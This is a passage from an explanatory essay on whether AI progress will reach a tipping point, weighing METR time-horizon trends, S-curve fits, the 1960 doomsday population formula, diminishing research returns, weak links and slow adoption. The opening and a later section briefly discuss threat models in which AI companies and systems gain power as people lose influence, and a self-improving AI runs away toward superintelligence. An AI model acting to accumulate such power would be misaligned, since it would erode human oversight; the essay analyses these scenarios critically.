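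Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the same companies would by then be shaping politics and culture, which would make resistance harder to organize. International competition strengthens their case against an outright ban, since a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. It is a weaker argument against sharing ownership, which a country could do while keeping the robots. The greater danger may be that people wait too long to act, because rising incomes and rapid growth could hide their loss of influence until employers and governments no longer depended on them.

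## The view that exponential trends cannot be extrapolated

Most of the arguments so far extend a trend beyond the period in which it was observed, and many sceptics object to doing this with any trend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, notes that the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months, and concludes that within six years they will be more than 1,000 times as capable as today. The arithmetic is correct, since ten doublings at that pace take five years and ten months. But the conclusion also assumes that the doubling will continue, and that a thousandfold rise in task difficulty is a thousandfold rise in ability.

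### How METR measures progress

The seven-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives each system a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do many of the same tasks as fast as they can. A system's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Readers often mistake it for how long a system can work by itself, which METR (2026) has tried to correct.

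METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each system's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. The chance can fall very gradually. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

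A model with an even chance of success overall can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's figures lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which has made the chart the most widely cited evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

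### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A logistic curve grows at the rate k(1 − A/K), where A is the current level, K is the ceiling, and k is the rate it would have without a ceiling. Growth is only 1 per cent slower than k when A is a hundredth of the ceiling, and 10 per cent slower when A is a tenth of it.

Suppose a capability doubles every four months at first. At a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time is still under four and a half months, a change too small for any current benchmark to detect. Thirteen months later, the capability reaches half its ceiling, and its growth rate has halved. After another thirteen months, it reaches nine-tenths of the ceiling and grows at a tenth of the original rate. A nearly perfect exponential trend can therefore end within about two years.

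METR prefers an exponential for two reasons. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when it fits a logistic curve using only data from the early part of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The second reason supports the critics as much as METR, because a ceiling that can't be estimated from the data could still be nearby.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the gains stop growing and begin to shrink, falls on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

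The comparison is biased toward the S-curve. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon, so a ten-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is two seconds or two hours, and the few newest models largely determine the fit. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues concede that the two methods aren't directly comparable.

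A new measurement soon exceeded the curve's ceiling. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 138 minutes for one released that August, so the implied ceiling was between three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured in December but the paper left out, was already near the top of that range. METR added Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, eleven days after the date on the preprint.

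Besides that curve, Ge and colleagues tried a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves. Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. One S-curve represents the basic language model, and the other represents reasoning, which companies add by training a model to work through a problem before it answers. The first curve's inflection point falls in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026.

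They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as its components level off one after another, and stops growing once they all have. For example, if five components each improve by 10 per cent a year, the product grows by 61 per cent a year. Once three of them level off, it grows by 21 per cent.

This result is also the strongest argument for extrapolation. As Kurzweil argued about computing, a trend made of S-curves can outlast every technology in it if replacements keep arriving. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about when Ge and colleagues estimate that gains from the older methods began to run out. Extending the trend assumes further inventions of that size. They have been common in AI over the past decade, so the assumption isn't unreasonable, but the trend can't be used to predict what the next one will be or when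 it will come.

### A formula that fitted two thousand years of data

A curve can fit data closely without representing the process that produced them. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* under which world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted

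N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to one, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, as in Kremer's later model. The typical error was about 7 per cent. Nobody should have taken the exact day seriously, since the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula ÷ actual |
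|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 |

The formula worked well for a third of a century. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, the halfway point, the real population was slightly above its prediction. A generation later the formula was useless. Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, the formula gives about 15 billion people in 2020.

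Von Foerster and his colleagues had checked their formula against the past. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is correct in calendar time, but nearly all of a hyperbola's growth occurs in the last 4 per cent of the time.

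They also had a mechanism to explain the trend. Because people can communicate, a large population can act as a team against nature, which improves living conditions and lets the population grow faster. Living conditions did improve, and food production more than kept pace with the number of people. But this didn't keep speeding up population growth, because of the fall in birth rates that Davidson blames for the wider slowdown. The average number of children per woman fell from about five in 1960 to fewer than two and a half today. This fall wasn't visible in the 24 estimates because the global decline had hardly begun.

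The speed of computer chips is a second example, in which physical limits ended the trend. Until about 2005, shrinking a transistor also cut its power consumption, so engineers could run chips faster without overheating them. Then leaking current ended that benefit, although transistors continued to shrink. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook on computer architecture, estimate that the speed of a single processor grew by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, which doubled it every 20 months. They put growth at 23 per cent a year until 2011, 12 per cent until 2015, and about 3.5 per cent after that, a rate at which doubling takes 20 years.

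Manufacturers got around part of the problem by putting many processors on one chip, and modern AI depends on such chips. But these chips fell short of Kurzweil's forecast of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from late 2022, cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary precision, which is short of the forecast by a factor of 240. At the low precision sufficient for much AI work, it is short by a factor of about 30.

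People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that their argument starts from a mechanism, AI doing AI research, and that they use trends mainly to estimate when it will happen. This distinguishes their argument from mere curve-fitting. But the population formula shows that a real feedback loop isn't enough to justify extrapolation, because a step in the loop may depend on conditions that growth itself changes.

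Ord also argues that such models can be useful over a limited range. Hyperbolic growth might match the true path only briefly and still cover a very large rise. The doomsday formula correctly predicted that population would roughly double in the 34 years after 1960, and a forecaster who had stopped there would have looked very accurate.

### How the choice of measure changes the shape

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration was a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, separated by shorter and shorter gaps. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones was among Kurzweil's sources, found that an S-curve fitted such data about as well as an exponential, and that on the S-curve the pace of change had already peaked.

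The choice of milestones is an even bigger problem, since nobody has a rule for what counts as one. People know and care more about recent events, so someone listing milestones in 1500 might also have found the gaps between them shrinking towards the present. Kurzweil combined 15 lists by different authors to reduce this bias, but nearly all of those authors were looking back from about the same time.

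Even with perfect data, the shape of a trend depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of players' strength and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year against an opponent whose rating stays fixed, ignoring draws.

| Year | Elo rating compared with opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
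|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 12 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Progress is linear in the ratings, exponential in the odds and S-shaped in the share of games won. None of these descriptions is wrong.

Most AI benchmarks resemble the last column. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they have to flatten even if the systems keep improving at the same pace. METR's time horizon has no such cap, but Ord compares it to an engineer's "mean time between failures", which has the opposite fault. A machine that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability goes ten times as long between mistakes, and at 100 per cent the measure is infinite. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

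The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger gain. They warn that among tasks longer than any in the present set, difficulty could again barely rise with length, or could rise steeply.

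Some abilities don't fit the scale because nobody can score them automatically. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked AI systems to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing which research to pursue is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so the exponential trend may describe only the part of AI research that is easiest to automate.

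The objection about measures has limits. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after a simple rescaling the results lay almost exactly on METR's line, so the straight line isn't an accident of measuring difficulty in minutes. Ord shows that claims about a finite-time singularity depend less on the choice of measure than claims about exponential growth do, because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. The economic tipping point concerns electricity, factories and robots, which people can count.

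### Where the trend line starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time depended heavily on how far back the data went. The last two columns extend each trend from 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
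| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,600 hours is most of a working year. The two forecasts differ only because they use different starting dates, but they have very different consequences for employers and governments.

A short window picks up a recent change of pace but contains fewer models, so an error in any one model's measurement matters more. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Another post, *How to game the METR plot*, notes that measured progress during most of 2025 depended on 14 tasks of one to four hours. Even in the larger set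 of tasks, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes modelling choices that affect the estimates as much or more. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without those that METR had made public. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent estimates by up to 35 per cent. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

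By May the task set had reached its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A test can measure a system's horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the system fails, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

The November update added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, nine months of growth would give a horizon of about 47 hours on the trend since 2024 and about 14 hours on the trend since 2019. A 40-hour working week is much closer to the first figure. The comparison is rough, because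 the tasks have changed and the figures are second-hand, but so far the trend since 2024 has been more accurate.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* made a reasonable case that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly while that share is small, but eventually this spending can grow only as fast as the total budget. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time of 3.6 months meant tenfold growth a year, but it could still come by the end of 2027.

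The choice of comparison period also complicates METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors.

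Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing a window for a reason they can state. The arrival of reasoning models is a good reason to treat the period since 2024 separately, though the forecast then depends on how long that method keeps working. Forecasters can also publish the results for several windows, as METR did in January, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice.

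### The forecasting record

People who doubted the trends have often been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

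Specialists who take rapid progress seriously have underestimated it too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, compared with METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic.

Enthusiasts have a poor record of their own, especially over longer periods. Kurzweil reviewed his 1999 predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the predictions to volunteers, who rated only about 42 per cent true or mostly true. A later group found more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false. Many of the failed predictions assumed that people would quickly adopt whatever faster computers made possible, so they would have failed even if the hardware forecasts had been perfect.

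*AI 2027*, a closely watched scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts that AI will automate AI research within about three years. When they graded the scenario in February 2026, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Yet Mowshowitz considers METR's finding on Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments can be right, because the grading covers progress across a range of measures, while METR's finding concerns how much AI speeds up research at a single company.

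Naam compares the forecasts with how AI performs on real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for requests that were unclear or impossible. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times higher.

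A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work doubled every four months, they would close it in 20 months. The gap by itself would therefore only delay what the forecasts predict. Naam's more damaging claim is that horizons in real work grow much more slowly than the forecasts assume. The evidence is that OpenAI's figure rose far less between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. But four months is a very short period, and staff probably hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress.

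## The view that diminishing returns and slow adoption will prevent a tipping point

Problems with measurement don't show that AI progress will slow down, but several economists, philosophers and computer scientists have given reasons to expect a slowdown based on how research and business work. Most of them still expect AI to matter a great deal, and doubt only that its progress will pass a threshold beyond which no one else can keep up. The economist Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most models of the AI research loop, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

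### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. It estimates the number of researchers that research spending could hire by dividing that spending by the wage of a skilled worker. It then divides the growth rate by this number to get research productivity.

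The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth has not increased. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", as quoted by the education website EdCentral, concludes that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

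Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites further examples, including a fall in new US drug approvals from more than 40 per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. The research blog Nintil questions the chip figures because they depend heavily on one company, Intel. It also mentions a 2020 follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, who applied Bloom and colleagues' method to China and Germany and found falling research productivity in both.

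An AI doing research to improve itself would face the same fall in productivity. Whether it could keep accelerating anyway depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces, which differs enormously between the two main cases.

| | Computer chips, 1971–2014 | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| What improved | Transistor density | Income per person |
| Time for it to double | 2 years | About 35 years |
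| Time for research effort to double | About 10 years | 13 years |
| Doublings of progress per doubling of effort | About 5 | About 0.4 |

If the researchers had been machines whose number rose in proportion to whatever they were improving, progress would have accelerated in chips but slowed in the wider economy. Each doubling of chip density would have doubled the workforce, when a fifth of a doubling was enough to maintain the pace. Each doubling of income would also have doubled the number of researchers, but steady growth required nearly three doublings. In the notation used earlier, λ is greater than β for chips and smaller for the economy. Taken alone, the chip figures are high enough for an explosion, even though sceptics often cite chips as the prime example of declining research productivity.

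The figure of 5 is probably too high, because a count of researchers misses most of the help that chip designers got from ever faster computers. Denser chips also don't translate into extra researchers until someone builds the factories to make them. Even so, the comparison shows why ideas can get harder to find in every field without settling whether diminishing returns will prevent a tipping point.

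### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in 2011 against Kurzweil's date of 2045. They held that science gets harder as it goes deeper, and called this the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

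AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and Allen and Greaves didn't expect either of the other approaches to succeed sooner. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day.

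Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it fits into about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. AI researchers made most of their progress without settling the question. They trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text and got systems that write software and solve olympiad problems, without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research itself, but engineers didn't need the detailed understanding of the brain that Allen and Greaves used as their main example.

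Naam gave a numerical example of a similar idea, which the essayist Gwern quotes. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2). That successor would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

The calculation is inconsistent with its own premise. If a team with an intelligence of 1 managed to build a mind of 2, then by the same rule that mind could build one of 2.8, and its successors would reach 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, approaching a limit of 4. The assumption still prevents an explosion, but intelligence would level off at about twice that of the first machine. The calculation also assumes that every designer has the same time and equipment. Gwern objects that arguments of this kind ignore the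 extra resources an AI could draw on, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large practical effects.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument so that opponents would have to name the step they reject. In the version by Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, there are three main premises:

1. People will create AI of at least human level.
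2. They will soon extend the method that produced it, and get AI more intelligent than any human.
3. That AI will lead to superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The third premise depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is half the one before, as in the earlier example of Good's machines, the total gain stays small however many generations follow.

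Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, and gave two answers. The first was that small differences in ability can have large results. He suggested that Alan Turing's design abilities were not so far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The second was that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build successors.

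Chalmers was cautious about timing. By "soon" he meant within decades, and steady growth of about 17 per cent a year would produce a hundredfold gain in 30 years. His argument therefore allows superintelligence to arrive without a tipping point. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

Thorstad did so twelve years later. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. But he doubts that AI would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he gives five reasons.

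Sustained hyperbolic growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. This seems right, but how unlikely the prediction looks at the outset depends on what we compare it with. In Roodman's curve, despite its faults since 1960, acceleration is the normal pattern of economic history.

**Diminishing research productivity.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, so later ones are harder to make, whether the researcher is a human or an AI. He acknowledges that Davidson and Roodman already include this effect in their models, so the disagreement is over its size. He also concedes that it may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objection is therefore much stronger against the idea of a machine thousands of times as intelligent as a person than against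 the explosion Chan and colleagues describe, which requires only several years of progress in a few months.

One step that is hard to improve can hold up the whole process. Economists have studied such bottlenecks under the name "weak links."

Everyone accepts that AI progress has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But we can't infer from these limits how far current AI is from the best possible AI, and Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence.

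**Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

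The argument relies mostly on this last reason, and part of the evidence for it depends on the choice of scale. Linear progress in the Elo ratings used for chess and Go is exponential progress in the odds of winning, and scores in the other fields often have a ceiling. A more basic problem is that Thorstad considers how intelligent a system is, while the recent models also include the number of systems, which does rise in proportion to computing power.

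The same issue decides his dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the rate at which AI improves is

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. If the system does its own design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and growth is exponential as long as recalcitrance stays constant. Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes growth hyperbolic. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite in 18 months.

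Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance by citing Moore's Law, assuming that computers had improved at a steady percentage rate with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort had risen 18-fold. His correction is fair but makes less difference than he suggests, because transistor density rose about three million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed for each additional unit of density still fell about 160,000-fold. If intelligence tracked density, Bostrom's conclusion would still hold almost entirely. To refute it, Thorstad needs his fifth reason, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

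Thorstad's objection to the example of Turing is stronger. The example is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns will stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but less able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ. Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments leave the proportionality thesis unproven. Neither included estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder. Later writers have used such estimates to defend a weaker version of the thesis.

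### Weak links

The tenfold limit that applies when people still do a tenth of the work is one case of a general formula. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of work sped up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
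| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, uses the idea to explain why computers haven't already transformed economic growth. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as they had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks AI could well push US growth above the 2 per cent a year of the past 150 years, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

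Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimated how much automation has contributed to past growth. Within a given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Twenty-four years after a task is automated, it is therefore about twice as productive as it would have been if people still did it. This process accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

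Weak links limit the benefit of improving any one task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an infinite supply of something that makes up 2 per cent of output, roughly software's share today, would make a country only about 2 per cent richer. This follows from the formula above with p = 0.02.

The model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports one set of results, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which extends Moore's Law to everything, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 (Bayesian Investor, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). That is less than half the usual threshold for explosive growth, but it would double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at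 least 30 per cent by then, mainly because the blog forecasts earlier automation than any of Jones's scenarios.

If machines eventually do the last tasks too, the bottleneck disappears. Suppose AI takes over another 5 per cent of the original work each year and does it instantly. The whole process runs twice as fast after ten years, four times as fast after 15, ten times after 18 and 20 times after 19. The speed-up after t years is 1/(1 − t/20), a hyperbola with a singularity in year 20. (Real machines would take some time over each task, so the speed would level off at a high value.) Steady automation can therefore lead to an abrupt acceleration. In this example, the remaining tasks delay the acceleration but do not prevent it, and the modest gains of the first decade are a poor guide to the speed at the end of the second.

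Weak links would prevent a tipping point only if some tasks stayed slow permanently. Physical processes plausibly could, as could decisions that the law reserves for people. The supply of computing power for experiments may limit AI research in the same way. But a permanent limit can still allow a large speedup. Even AI research limited to ten times its present speed could produce an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

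Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks even while they slow the benefits, because breaking one link can break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering couldn't run an economy by itself, but it might help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Slow adoption

An AI that could do every task would change little until people put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that widespread use will take decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people will absorb it much as they absorbed electricity and the internet, and can stay in control of it, not because they think it is unimportant.

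Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption has an early phase, when individuals try the products, and a later one, when organizations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Early adopters use the editors to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually mean software tailored to each person. Most benchmarks measure only invention, which can advance quickly while the later stages move slowly.

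Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because they kept a layout designed around a central drive shaft. The big improvements came roughly 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. These changes required new skills and new ways of managing people as well as new equipment.

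Mistakes in high-risk settings slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal tests. In practice, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test the next product for longer, however capable it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, despite having much the same brains, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a clever AI system with no money, equipment or permission to act would not be powerful, and people who used AI as a tool would become more powerful as it improved. Chance may also limit what extra intelligence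 can achieve. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to forecast elections little better than trained people do, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable.

In a May 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". In a July post, they asked whether AI could slow science, given that the production of research papers has grown much faster than scientific progress.

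The claim about power is right about intelligence on its own, but it depends on people continuing to withhold the other ingredients of power from AI systems. Companies have commercial reasons to give these systems accounts, budgets and authority, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that hold back to lose out to competitors. Intelligence could then become the scarce input, because AI systems would be given the others as part of their work.

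The comparison with electricity has weaknesses too. Factory owners needed wires, motors and often new buildings, whereas AI reaches customers through computers and phones they already own. People can therefore start using it much sooner, although reorganizing a company around AI is a much bigger change than trying a chatbot.

A more important difference is that AI might do much of the work of adoption itself, by connecting old computer systems, rewriting procedures and training staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI system that could do a remote employee's whole job might require little reorganization, since companies already know how to give an employee a manager and a list of tasks. This reply depends on a degree of reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI will reach quickly. Even reliable AI could still face disputes over who pays for its mistakes and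 fail to win regulatory approval.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects their conclusion but accepts much of their timetable, and thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. A technology can spread gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike any earlier one, so a slow start doesn't show that AI is normal. The history of electricity is better evidence about the next decade or two than about where the process ends.

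Slow adoption also limits AI research much less than it limits the economy, because AI companies use new systems in their own laboratories first. A software explosion could happen while most offices and hospitals still worked as they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to the economic tipping point, which would require AI to run mines, factories and power stations, where equipment lasts for decades and mistakes can kill people.

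## Is the research feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

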